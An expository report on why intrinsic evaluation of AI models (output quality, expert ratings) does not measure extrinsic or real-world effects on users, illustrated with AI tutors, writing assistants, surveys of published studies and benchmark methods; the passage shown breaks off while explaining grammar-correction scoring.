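# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of Human-AI Systems: Why Model Quality Does Not Measure System Effectiveness

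## Models, systems and the people who use them

Developers and researchers evaluate AI in two broad ways. Intrinsic evaluation judges what the AI produces, for example by checking its answers against a key or asking experts to grade its text. Extrinsic evaluation measures an effect on something outside the AI, usually the people who use it, such as whether pupils learn more or a doctor finishes the paperwork sooner. Intrinsic evaluation is cheaper and by far the more common, and people can easily mistake its results for a measure of those effects.

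A model can produce good output without helping the people who use it, as an invented example shows. A school buys a tool in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) comments on the argument and grammar of students' draft essays. Experienced teachers read a few hundred of these comments and rate them highly. At the end of the year, the students write no better than students at a similar school without the tool. The teachers may have judged the comments correctly, but their ratings did not measure the effect on students' writing. The students may have skipped the comments, accepted every correction without working out what had been wrong, or received sound advice on a problem they were not yet ready to fix.

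### The parts of the tool and its surroundings

The essay tool has three parts, and an evaluator has to decide which of them to evaluate. The model is the trained component that turns an input (the draft) into an output (the comments). The interface is what the student sees and clicks on. Ordinary software connects the two, and might add the teacher's marking criteria to the draft before the model receives it. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard form for describing evaluations, uses "human-AI system" for these three parts together. In this report, the term also includes the students, because feedback has no effect until somebody acts on it.

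The "setup" is wider still. Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers, computer scientists at Cambridge, used this word for a system together with its people and context. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Sparck Jones compares the layers to an onion, with a grammar analyser inside a larger language component, inside a complete program, inside a setup. The essay tool's setup includes the teacher who assigns the essays, the marking scheme, the students' other English lessons, and whether the comments arrive before or after the grade. Any of these could change the result while the model stays the same. Sparck Jones calls them environment variables, to distinguish them from the system's internal parameters, and warns that evaluators easily focus too much on the system and too little on the environment.

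### Intrinsic and extrinsic criteria

That warning motivated the whole framework. In *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Sparck Jones (1993) reviewed how researchers tested software that handles human language. In their summary of the review, a chapter of the *CLARE* project report, they complain that evaluators had concentrated on systems without paying enough attention to their surroundings, and had often failed to make clear exactly what they were evaluating.

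The problem was acute in language software because so much of it was general-purpose. Hardly anyone wants a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, for its own sake. One can score its analyses against a linguist's, but a good score does not show whether a translation program that uses the parser will translate any better. Sparck Jones concluded that intrinsic tests of such systems have limited value, and that the systems need extrinsic tests in a variety of environments.

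*CLARE* gives an example in a chapter on the project's industrial partners. The oil company BP used the software to build a prototype that answered typed questions about a mock personnel database. Staff who saw a demonstration liked the prototype, but none of BP's businesses paid for further work because the costs were high, the benefits were hard to quantify, and people found graphical interfaces good enough.

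The definitions distinguish a system's internal objective, which is what its designers built it to do, from its function, which is the part it plays in the setup around it. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a rapporteur's summary of a talk by Sparck Jones, quotes the wording from her 1996 book with Galliers. Intrinsic criteria are "those relating to a system's objective", and extrinsic criteria are "those relating to its function", meaning its role in the setup's purpose. The essay tool's objective is to produce accurate and usable comments on a draft, and its function in the school is to help produce better writers.

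This wording separates the choice of what to evaluate from the choice of criterion, so it doesn't tie "intrinsic" to models or "extrinsic" to people. The book's example is machine translation. For the translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one. For the whole translation system, including the editors, the speed of producing a finished translation is intrinsic, and the translation's usefulness to somebody scanning the literature is extrinsic. A similar table can be made for the essay tool.

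| On trial | Intrinsic criterion | Extrinsic criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Teachers rate the model's comments on 300 stored essays against a rubric, a list of qualities with marks for each | Two groups of students use the same tool, one group with the old model behind it and one with the new; at the end of the year both write an essay without the tool |
| Human-AI system | Observers watch students submit drafts, and count how often the comments arrive within a minute and the student finds the sentence each one refers to | One group of students has the tool and a similar group does not; at the end of the year both write an essay without it |

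An extrinsic test of a model can be done without people. Van Miltenburg (2023), in *Evaluating NLG systems*, notes that researchers also use the term "extrinsic evaluation" for swapping one module of a text-generating program for another and measuring how much the final text improves. Belz, in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, cites an experiment of this type in which researchers put eight parsers in turn into a search tool for biomedical papers. The parsers ranked differently by their effect on the search results than by their published accuracy scores.

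The criterion depends on the subject being evaluated, so moving the subject's boundary can change the label. Sparck Jones gives the example of an imaginary program, PlanS, that teaches architecture students to design houses. When the subject is the program and its students together, she classes the students' speed of learning as an intrinsic criterion, because the purpose of that setup is fast learning. When the subject is only the typed-language interface, she classes testing whether students produce better plans with it than with menus as an extrinsic evaluation. By the same logic, better essays would be an intrinsic criterion for the school's English course. This usage is consistent, but later writers mostly draw the boundary around the software. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how researchers ran an evaluation, uses "extrinsic" only for effects on something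 outside the system, such as the performance of a larger program or of a user at a task.

### Impact evaluation

Extrinsic evaluation can take place in a laboratory, so Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, treats impact evaluation as a separate, third category. In an impact evaluation, an organisation deploys a system and measures how real use changes the organisation's "key performance indicators", the figures it already cares about. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2025) explains the difference with two studies of software that drafts notes of medical consultations.

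Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five clinicians listen to 57 mock consultations, in which an actor played the patient, and timed them as they corrected notes written by several models. This is extrinsic evaluation because the study measures clinicians' work rather than the quality of a text, but no real patient's record depended on the result. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, Moramarco timed clinicians working with a single system already in service. They edited notes about real patients during or straight after the consultation, as part of a normal working day. For the essay tool, the corresponding contrast is between students who revise a supplied draft in a supervised hour and students who use the tool, or ignore it, on their own homework for a year.

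Mock consultations have the advantage of testing every model on the same conversations. Systems in service usually have different users, so there is no common test set and it is harder to compare several models. However, evaluating systems in service measures the quantity of interest directly. Reiter adds that this avoids the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. That seems right only to the extent that the organisation has chosen the right indicator. For example, a school that counts the hours of marking saved has carried out an impact evaluation, but it has not measured the effect on its students' writing.

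Such studies are very rare in research on language software. Reiter searched the titles and abstracts of the 105,850 papers then in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found 45 that reported a measured impact. He estimates that the true share is about 0.1 per cent, allowing for papers his keywords missed.

### Disagreement over the terms

Ma and colleagues propose a five-question form, the SPHERE card, which includes the choice between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation among several others. Here are the card's options, with answers for two possible evaluations of the essay tool.

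| Question on the card | Options | Teachers rate the comments | Year-long comparison of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under evaluation? | Model or system; effectiveness, efficiency or satisfaction | Model; effectiveness | System; effectiveness |
| How? | Intrinsic or extrinsic; quantitative or qualitative | Intrinsic; quantitative | Extrinsic; quantitative |
| Who takes part? | Experts, intended users, fixed automatic measures, or AI models acting as judges | Experts | Intended users |
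| Over what time? | Immediate, short-term (minutes or hours) or long-term (days or more) | Immediate | Long-term |
| How do researchers check the evaluation? | Reliability (is the result consistent?) and validity (does it capture what they meant to measure?) | Agreement between teachers | Assignment of students by chance |

Researchers disagree on whether users' reactions are intrinsic or extrinsic measures. Ma and colleagues class the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on how easy a product is to use, as intrinsic, and engagement and enjoyment as extrinsic. Diyi Yang of Stanford, a member of the same team, gives a different list in the teaching slides *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*. Yang's intrinsic measures include how often users accept the AI's suggestions and how likely they are to recommend the system, while the extrinsic ones include knowledge tests and changes in behaviour.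 *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of comments on English learners' essays, classes teachers' ratings as intrinsic, and student feedback and engagement metrics as extrinsic.

When a student clicks "accept" on a comment, the click counts towards an intrinsic score on Yang's list and would probably count towards an extrinsic one in the essay study. Both choices are defensible, because the student is outside the model but is doing little more than judging its output, before the comment has had any effect. Someone who reads of "positive extrinsic results" may therefore think that students learned, when they only liked the comments.

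From here on, we call users' likes, ratings, clicks and acceptances "usage and rating data", whatever label the researchers gave them. "Extrinsic" without a qualifier refers to an effect on what people achieve or learn.

### Scores, comparisons and noise

Suppose teachers mark revised essays out of 100. The model revises a set of drafts by itself and averages 82, which is the model-alone score. Students who revise the same drafts with the tool average 74, which is the user-with-AI score. Comparable students without the tool average 66, so the uplift is 8 points. A month later, both groups write a new essay without the tool. The students who had used it average 67, and the others average 66. This is an unaided test, and it is probably the measure that matters most to a school.

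These figures are invented, but large gaps do occur between the score a model gets alone and the score its users get with it. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, cites a study of health queries in which language models did well when they received the case directly, and much worse when real people discussed it with them.

The uplift calculation works only if the groups are comparable. If students decide for themselves whether to use the tool, the keener ones may pick it up, and they might have improved anyway. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or whole classes by chance to use the system or to join a comparison group, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Reiter describes a trial that he and colleagues ran on software for writing letters to smokers. They randomly divided 2,553 smokers into three groups. One group received letters that the software had tailored to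 their questionnaire answers, another received a fixed letter, and the third received a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later, the fixed-letter group had the highest quit rate, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Without that group, anyone who quit after receiving a tailored letter would have seemed to show that tailoring worked.

Points on different tests are not directly comparable, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, and an effect in SDs is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. If essay marks have an SD of 10, the uplift of 8 points is 0.8 SD and the one-point gain on the unaided test is 0.1 SD. If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile, and a gain of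 0.8 SD to about the 79th. Effects in SDs still need careful comparison, because one point is a larger fraction of an SD in a class of very similar students than in a mixed one.

Part of the variation in any set of marks is noise, from causes such as a strict marker or a bad morning. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences. For these essays the variance, which is the square of the SD, is 100, so if 30 of that comes from noise, the reliability is 0.7. Expert ratings of AI output can be much less reliable than people expect. Ma and colleagues fill in a card for LearnLM-Tutor, an AI tutor whose replies were rated by about 60 teaching experts. The experts' agreement was 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Taking several ratings of each reply, as the LearnLM-Tutor researchers did, reduces the noise but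 doesn't help if the rubric measures the wrong thing.

A surrogate is an easily measured score that stands in for the outcome that matters. Belz gives the example of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers blood cholesterol but had no effect on overall mortality. The teachers' ratings of the essay comments are also a surrogate if the school uses them to predict whether its students will write better. Belz argues that language researchers had not recognized human ratings in general as surrogates, and had checked automatic scores against judges' opinions without checking those opinions against anything else. In one experiment that Belz cites, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but did better on a diagnosis test when they used the descriptions.

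## Deciding what claim the evaluation must support

The doctors' ratings in Belz's example were good evidence that doctors like graphs, but not that graphs help them diagnose. An evaluator can avoid this kind of mistake by writing down the claim before choosing the test.

Most claims about AI tutors and writing assistants are versions of one of these six.

| Claim | Evaluation that supports it | Tutoring outcome | Writing outcome | Common over-reading |
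|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are correct | Check stored outputs against a key | Share of worked solutions without an error | Share of suggested corrections that are right | "It can teach" |
| Experts judge them good | Experts rate outputs against a rubric | Teachers' marks for the tutor's hints | Editors' marks for comments on drafts | "Students will benefit" |
| People use and like them | Usage records and questionnaires | Sessions per week; student ratings | Share of suggestions that writers accept | "It works" |
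| People do better while using the system | Comparable people do the same task with and without it | Practice problems solved with the tutor open | Quality of the document, or time spent on it | "They have learned" |
| People do better afterwards without it | Unaided test of people who had the system and comparable people who did not | Score on a later exam | Quality of a new essay written alone | "Schools that buy it will see the same gain" |
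| Results improve in ordinary deployment | Impact evaluation with a fair comparison | Exam results in schools that adopt the tutor | An office's turnaround time; a school's writing results | "It will work anywhere, and so will the next version" |

The table orders claims by how much else has to go right between the model's output and the result, not by the quality of the studies. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) use a similar five-level ladder in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* to review research on language-model tutors, and they point out that a careful study of teaching quality can be better run than a weak study of learning. A claim further down the table also does not imply the ones above it. For example, an office might answer its letters faster for years while its staff get no better at writing unaided.

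### Why no claim follows from the one before it

A tutor can solve every algebra problem correctly and still teach badly, because the easiest way to be correct is to hand over the solution. Adak and colleagues note that a good tutor often withholds the answer and instead asks a question or points out the mistake. They cite Shi and colleagues (2026), in whose work tutors tuned to give direct answers scored high on task success but low on teaching quality. Similarly, a writing tool that makes forty correct comments on punctuation gives poor feedback if the essay has no argument.

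Students may also dislike what experts admire. Many designers of AI tutors favour the Socratic style, in which the tutor leads the student through questions. Blasco and Charisi (2025) gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain an hour with a chatbot. The Socratic version engaged them more, but they found it less helpful than the direct one. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford summarise this experiment in the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of causal research that is also the source of several examples below. Blasco and Charisi compared tutoring styles rather than expert ratings, so their result only illustrates the gap between expert and student opinion. It also shows that students can use a tutor more but like it less, so an evaluator should report "use" and "like" separately.

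People can enjoy using a tool that doesn't improve their work. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) recounts an early experiment by Clark in which people using prototype creative writing tools found the collaboration satisfying, but wrote no better than people working unaided. Reiter (2025), in *More on evaluating impact*, describes a better-measured case from programming, a trial in which Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks, half of them with AI assistance. The developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI, yet thought it had helped them. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 per cent figure is mainly of historical interest, but people have not obviously become better at judging their own speed.

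An AI system can improve students' work while they use it without improving their later work on their own, because a student can carry out a suggestion without learning how to do the same thing again. Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teaching assistants AI-suggested comments to use when grading essays in an American economics course with 354 students. Students who received the AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better but did not score significantly higher on a later test. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 155 university students who received AI feedback on mathematical proofs. Early access improved their homework but had no significant effect on their unaided exam scores. In both studies, chance could account for the difference in later scores, but this does not prove that the effect was zero.

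Finally, researchers running a supervised session can make sure that students open the tutor, but in ordinary use nobody does. Adak and colleagues cite a study by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, in which long-term access did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations. Even when students use a tutor, it may take time from something else. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a maths practice platform for 6,997 students in 20 American schools. The students practised more slowly and completed fewer questions, and their delayed test results did not improve overall. By contrast, Heldreth and colleagues (2026) recruited 58 high school students to study neuroscience with an AI-adapted textbook, and these students outscored users of an ordinary digital textbook three to seven days later. The tools and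 subjects also differed, so the setting is not the only possible explanation for the different results. Still, a school could not reliably predict its own results from the smaller study alone.

### Which outcome matters depends on the purpose

An office that buys a writing assistant usually wants the document, so a clear, accurate customer letter that goes out a day sooner is a success no matter who wrote it. Teachers, however, set essays to give students practice and to see what each student can do, and an essay that AI improved may serve neither purpose.

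The same result can therefore be a success for one buyer and a failure for another. In another trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours, against 5.8 hours for the others, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. An employer who only needed the presentation would be pleased with the time saved, provided the quality was as good, but a lecturer who had assigned it to help students learn the material would be dissatisfied because they retained less.

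An office may only need to know how a tool affects time and errors. In the deployment study from his doctoral thesis, Moramarco found that clinicians edited computer-generated drafts of consultation notes 9 per cent faster than they wrote notes themselves, with slightly fewer mistakes. He didn't need to test whether the clinicians had become better at writing notes. Reiter comments that a 9 per cent time saving might not cover the tool's cost.

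Unaided tests are sometimes useful in offices too, and document quality is sometimes the right measure in schools. A law firm that expects its trainees to be checking AI drafts in five years has a reason to care what they can do alone. A science teacher might reasonably let a student with dyslexia use a writing assistant for a lab report, because the report is meant to show the science.

A system may also affect other people more than it affects its users. Roy and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT cut lesson preparation for science teachers in England by 25 minutes a week, or 31 per cent, with no loss of quality in the lesson plans. But when Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers in Türkiye a teaching-support chatbot for a semester, their students' motivation and confidence fell, while average exam scores did not change. The tools and countries differed, so the second trial does not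 overturn the first, but it is a good reason to measure student outcomes even when the purpose is to save teachers time.

A usable claim names the people, the task, the comparison, the date of the test and whether the AI is present. For the essay tool from the previous section, a school might write, "After a year with the tool, our 14-year-olds will write better essays without it than similar students who got only their teacher's comments." Most of the easier tests can't support this claim. Stating it also keeps the school from switching its measure of success to the number of accepted comments if the essays turn out no better.

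### How often researchers test each claim

Surveys of published research find plenty of evidence about outputs and users' opinions, but much less about learning or results in ordinary use. Each survey counts something different, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Ma and colleagues applied their SPHERE card to 39 systems built on language models to see how researchers evaluate whole systems. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between January 2022 and September 2024, and kept 18 from language-technology venues and 21 from human-computer interaction venues. Ten of the 18 language-technology papers and 20 of the 21 others included an extrinsic evaluation.

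That result is weaker than it looks because Ma and colleagues count engagement and enjoyment as extrinsic. Of the 25 papers with a quantitative extrinsic evaluation, eight reported only users' answers on rating scales, which can support only a claim about whether users liked the system. Only two of the 39 papers covered a system that people had used in ordinary life, one for three days and the other for more than six months. The survey left out education and medical journals, where researchers may evaluate systems differently.

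Only five of the 39 papers reported studies with more than 30 participants. If researchers split 30 people into two equal groups, the group averages must differ by about 0.75 standard deviations (SD) to be statistically significant on a standard test. Designs in which each person tries both versions need fewer people. Real effects on learning can be far smaller. When Chung and colleagues (2026) adapted the order of exercises for Taiwanese high school students learning to program, unaided test scores rose by 0.15 SD in a trial of 770 students.

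Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each supported. Their levels are cumulative, so a study that measured learning also counts towards the earlier levels.

| Evidence at this level or higher | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching in the tutor's replies | 76 (86.4%) |
| Effect on a task or on the student's behaviour | 27 (30.7%) |
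| Learning by real students | 10 (11.4%) |
| Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 (1.1%) |

Adak and colleagues warn that these are not failure rates, since many of the papers concern a component, such as a simulated student, and were not meant to show that anyone learned. But even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured human learning. The last row contains only one study partly because its criterion is strict. Walker and colleagues list several trials that tested learners days or weeks after the teaching.

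Research on writing assistants has a similar gap. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations from 2015 to 2024 of tools that support creative work, including writing. Ninety per cent measured the user's experience of the tool, and 54 per cent measured the quality of what people made with it. Only 15 per cent measured any benefit to the users themselves, such as learning or well-being, and 13 papers measured whether users' own abilities had developed.

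Impact evaluations are the rarest kind. Reiter found the 45 he counted in the ACL Anthology by searching in two stages. He first read the abstracts of all 122 papers in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, a large language-technology conference, because papers about real applications seemed most likely to include such evaluations. Ten of them had figures from a deployed system. These ten shared so little vocabulary that his two best search terms, "deployed" and "A/B test" (an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product), matched only six. He then searched titles and abstracts in the whole archive for those terms and three others. Of the 537 papers this search returned, 41 qualified, and adding the four industry papers that the search terms had missed brought the total to 45.

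The 45 papers are 0.04 per cent of the archive. Reiter estimates the true share at 0.1 per cent, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2. If the search terms missed four in ten relevant papers everywhere, the 41 hits would imply about 68 papers, or 0.06 per cent, so his estimate allows for a higher miss rate outside the industry track. That is a reasonable guess, and impact evaluations would be very rare even at 0.2 per cent. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the impact study at least half a page and a table or figure.

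Reiter's figure of 0.1 per cent describes what one research community publishes, and the industry as a whole may evaluate impact much more often. He counted only studies with numbers and searched only one archive, although medical journals also publish trials of language software. His total includes theoretical papers that had no system to deploy. Several people in companies also told him that they run impact evaluations but can't publish them because their employers treat the results as confidential. Reiter adds that companies are very reluctant to publish negative results about their own products, so the published studies probably overrepresent positive results.

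In education, causal studies are less rare, but few are strong. At the end of June 2026 the Stanford repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and Walker and colleagues counted 52 that met their standard for causal evidence, about 3 per cent. Many more papers attempted causal research than met the standard. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning them by chance. A language model screened most of these, researchers reviewed the 97 that remained, and 32 passed. The model may have rejected some good studies, and the repository draws mainly on preprints, so it may miss work published only in journals.

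Not all of the 52 studies concern learning, either. Islam and colleagues (2026), for example, randomly assigned 42 students to different ways of working with AI and measured how credible they found it. Random assignment strengthens a conclusion about cause, but only for the outcome the researchers measured.

### The case for testing outputs

None of this makes intrinsic evaluation a poor substitute for the real thing. It does several jobs that a trial with users does badly.

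Tests on stored drafts are cheaper than a trial and easier to repeat. A developer who changes the essay tool's instructions can run the new version on the same 300 drafts that day, and again after every later change. A year-long trial produces one result, possibly for a model that the supplier has since replaced. Cheap, repeatable tests also let many groups compare their methods on the same data. Reiter, a prominent advocate of impact studies, credits evaluation on test sets with driving progress in speech recognition and machine translation.

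Output tests also help locate faults. If students write no better after a year with the tool, their final essays can't show whether the comments were wrong, too vague or unread. Checking the comments can settle the first two. A bad result is also often enough to reject a tool. A school that learns an AI maths tutor gets a fifth of its solutions wrong probably doesn't need a trial to turn it down, although a good result would not have been enough to justify buying it.

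Small user studies can miss rare failures. Reiter gives the example of a medical model whose output is harmful in 0.1 per cent of cases, which would be unacceptable. If each conversation carried that risk independently, a study in which 30 users each had ten conversations would have about a 74 per cent chance of including no harmful output. Developers can run many thousands of test conversations without exposing patients or students to them, but they still have to monitor the system in use because people will do things that no tester thought of.

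Reiter wants researchers to include an impact evaluation at least some of the time when they propose a system for real use, much as medical researchers run clinical trials mainly to guide decisions about treatment. He does not expect one in every paper, and thinks it would be out of place in theoretical or speculative work. He also recognises the obstacles, including time, money and the need for a partner willing to deploy the system. He expects that in 2036 most evaluations will still use simpler and cheaper methods, but a significant minority will measure impact.

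This seems about right, as long as authors keep their claims within their evidence.

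## Testing the model alone

A test without users can support the claims that a model's outputs are correct and that experts judge them good, but not the other four claims in the previous section's table. To test a tutor or a writing assistant, the evaluator collects inputs such as students' mistakes or unedited drafts, runs each one through the model, compares the outputs with an answer key or a rubric, and computes a score. The comparison is the hardest step, because there are many good ways to reply to a confused student or rewrite a clumsy paragraph.

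### Grading a tutor's single replies

Many tutor tests cover the moment in a maths lesson when the student has just made a mistake and the tutor has to reply. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, collected 192 conversations that stop at this point and named the collection MRBench. They prompted seven language models to write the next reply as an expert tutor would. Adding replies from human tutors gave them 1,596 replies to grade.

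Four graders shared the work of judging whether each reply recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the final answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, makes the next step clear, fits the student's earlier messages, has an encouraging tone and sounds natural. Most of these questions have three labels: "yes", "to some extent" and "no". The score on each question is the percentage of replies with the label the researchers wanted, which is "no" for revealing the answer. Here are some of the results.

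| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Does not reveal the answer | Gives guidance | Makes the next step clear | Encouraging tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76% | 91% | 67% | 76% | 92% |
| Human novice (60 conversations only) | 43% | 80% | 12% | 2% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 53% | 76% | 46% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94% | 81% | 77% | 74% | 16% |

The novices' responses show why the rubric needs several questions. Novices seldom revealed the answer, but often only because they wrote nothing beyond a comment like "this is a good try". GPT-4 nearly always spotted the mistake, but it revealed the answer 47 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 (2023) and Llama-3.1-405B (2024), so the rubric is now more useful than the ranking.

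Llama-3.1-405B scored above the human experts on five of the eight questions, but this doesn't show that it is the better teacher. Maurya and colleagues did not estimate how much each question matters, so there is no sound way to add up the scores. The experts may also have had reasons for the replies that lost marks. A teacher who asks "how did you get 50?" has not pointed out the mistake but may be about to do so in the next turn, which a test of single replies doesn't include.

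The material and the graders also limit the conclusions. In 132 of the 192 conversations, a language model played the student. The graders had postgraduate degrees in computer science. The researchers did not require teaching experience, arguing that graders only needed to understand middle-school maths and judge the replies as a potential user would. This reasoning seems fine for deciding whether a reply reveals the answer, but less convincing for deciding whether its guidance is good. Maurya and colleagues also point out that their scheme does not consider what students learn, which usually shows only after the conversation ends.

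### Training programs to do the grading

Eight labels for each of 1,596 replies is nearly 13,000 judgements, which is too many to repeat for every new model. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to automate the work. More than 50 teams competed to build a grader of tutors, so the published scores do not describe how well any AI teaches.

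The organisers gave the teams 2,476 replies with human labels for four of the MRBench questions. The teams' programs then predicted the labels on 1,547 further replies. The main measure was macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of the program's uses of that label that were right, with recall, the share of true cases that the program found. Macro F1 is the average over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Most replies do recognise the mistake, so a program that always answered "yes" to the question of whether they do would be right 74 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 28 out of 100.

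The best entries reached 72 for recognising the mistake, 71 for a clear next step, 60 for locating the mistake and 58 for guidance. When the organisers merged "yes" with "to some extent", the best scores rose to between 79 and 92. These automatic graders could therefore pick out replies with no guidance, but they were poor at telling good guidance from mediocre, the distinction a developer would want when choosing between two decent tutors.

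Across all the entries, their predictions also differed from the human labels more often for the experts' replies (37 per cent) than for GPT-4's (20 per cent). Anyone who used such a grader to compare people with GPT-4 would measure the two with different accuracy. In a separate track, the best program identified which of nine tutors had written a reply with about 97 per cent accuracy. If styles are that recognisable, a grader could learn to reward a style instead of good teaching. Evaluators should therefore check a grader's errors separately for each tutor, as Kochmar and colleagues did.

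### Benchmarks graded by a model

Another way to automate grading is to give a general-purpose language model the reply and a rubric, and ask it for the marks. Researchers call this model a judge. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) used one to grade replies to 1,490 prompts written by human experts. The prompts cover six science and maths subjects and three tasks: adapting an explanation to a student, assessing the student's work, and giving hints. More than half include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work, according to Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark.

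Each prompt has its own checklist of 3 to 39 criteria, for a total of 15,220. The checklists make the judge's job easier because "Does the reply mention that the student dropped a minus sign in line three?" is closer to a question of fact than "Is the guidance good?" When the benchmark came out in October 2025, every leading model met less than 60 per cent of the criteria for guiding students, diagnosing their problems and supporting their reasoning. The Claude models were the best at supporting active learning but trailed in the other two jobs, so the best choice of model depended on the job.

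*MathTutorBench* (2025) uses a smaller scoring model that its developers trained for the purpose. They tested it on pairs of replies to the same student, one from an expert teacher and one from a novice, and counted how often it rated the expert's reply higher. This check is sensible, but passing it does not prove that the scorer measures teaching quality. The novice replies in MRBench, which come from the same collection, were short and vague, so a scorer could do quite well by rating longer replies higher. The main finding was a trade-off between solving problems and teaching, which is one more reason not to choose a tutor by its exam scores. The paper does not offer the benchmark as a replacement for studies of learning.

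Newer benchmarks mostly cover particular subjects and kinds of student, and there is still a wide range of scores:

- *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests help with block-based programming, in which children build programs by joining blocks on a screen. Overall scores for 11 models ran from 49 to 89 per cent in July. Nearly all the models had a good tone and suitable vocabulary, but accuracy about what the blocks do ranged from 41 to 94 per cent, and the models were weak at not giving away answers.
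- *MMTutorBench* (2026) uses maths problems that include images, and a judge with a separate rubric for each problem. All 12 models fell well short of human tutors.
- *TutorCaseBench* (2026) concerns students with challenging behaviour. A language model derives a checklist for each student from evidence about which strategies have worked or backfired with that student. In October, the strongest of 11 models met a rubric criterion in 55.8 per cent of open-ended cases.

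These percentages can't be compared, because each depends on how hard its rubric's criteria are to meet. Small gaps within one benchmark may not mean much either. *CSTutorBench* has 17 questions, so the one-point gap between its second- and third-ranked models is no reason to prefer either.

Most of these tests also treat revealing the answer as bad teaching. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compares the criteria of four educational benchmarks and finds a rule against it, under different names, in at least three of them. *MMTutorBench* also penalises a full solution. Maurya and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that their conversations are short and the mistakes come early, so there is still time for a hint. The rule is less suitable for a student who has already had three hints and is about to give up. A tutor that never shows a worked solution would get full marks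 on this criterion, although some students need one.

Developers can also train a tutor towards the rubric. *TACT* (2026) describes an English-language tutor trained on a classification of teaching moves and tested on 78 tutoring exchanges. The judge sees the human teacher's reply and the "correct" move, which are hidden from the tutor. One of the five criteria is whether the tutor's move matches the correct one. A gain on this criterion shows that the training worked as intended, but provides little evidence about whether the classification describes the best way to teach English.

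### Simulated students

Single replies can't show whether an AI tutor remembers what a student has already tried or still gives useful hints after the fifth wrong answer. To test this without recruiting students, researchers have a second language model play the student. They write a description of the student, let the two models talk for several turns, and have a judge grade the transcript. *ELBench* (2026) includes such a test and scores the quality of the teaching as well as the final answer.

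The description of the simulated student matters a great deal. *DeepTutor* (2026) introduces a benchmark called TutorBench, which is unrelated to Scale's benchmark of the same name. It is built from university textbooks and research papers, with three learner profiles for each collection of material. Each profile gives the learner's background, their reason for studying, and the topics they know well, partly know or don't know. Human reviewers check that the profiles are plausible and that the tasks fit the gaps. Unlike real students, the profiles provide an exact record of what the learner doesn't know, so an evaluator can check whether the tutor found the gap.

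Simulated students are also cheap and can be used repeatedly, so a developer can test ten versions of a tutor with the same student overnight. This is a good way to find tutors that contradict themselves, lose track of the problem or give away the solution when the student asks a second time.

However, the model playing the student can usually do the maths already. It may respond as if it understands after one hint because tutoring conversations in its training text tend to go that way. It doesn't act bored, skip the explanation or open another tab unless the evaluator writes this into the description, which means guessing how often real students do it. If a simulated student answers the last question correctly, the evaluator learns only that the conversation was the kind that ends with a correct answer, since no one has learned any maths. The same objection applies to simulated users of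 question-answering systems, which the next section discusses.

### Scoring grammar corrections

Writing assistants have one job with something close to an answer key. A teacher or editor can correct a learner's sentence, and an evaluator can then check whether the assistant made the same corrections. The standard software for this is ERRANT, which Christopher Bryant, Mariano Felice and Ted Briscoe released in 2017. It works as follows:

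1. A person corrects the original sentence. The corrected version is the reference.
2. ERRANT lines up the original with the reference and lists the differences as edits. Each edit has a position, the new wording and a type, such as verb tense or a missing article.
3. ERRANT does the same with the original and the assistant's version.
4. An edit by the assistant counts as correct only if both its position and its wording match an edit in the reference.

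Suppose the assistant proposes 10 edits to an essay, 7 of them match, and the reference has 14. Precision, the share of proposed edits that are correct, is 7/10 = 0.70. Recall, the share of the reference's edits that the assistant found, is 7/14 = 0.50. The usual summary is a weighted average of the two named F0.5, which treats recall as half as important as precision:

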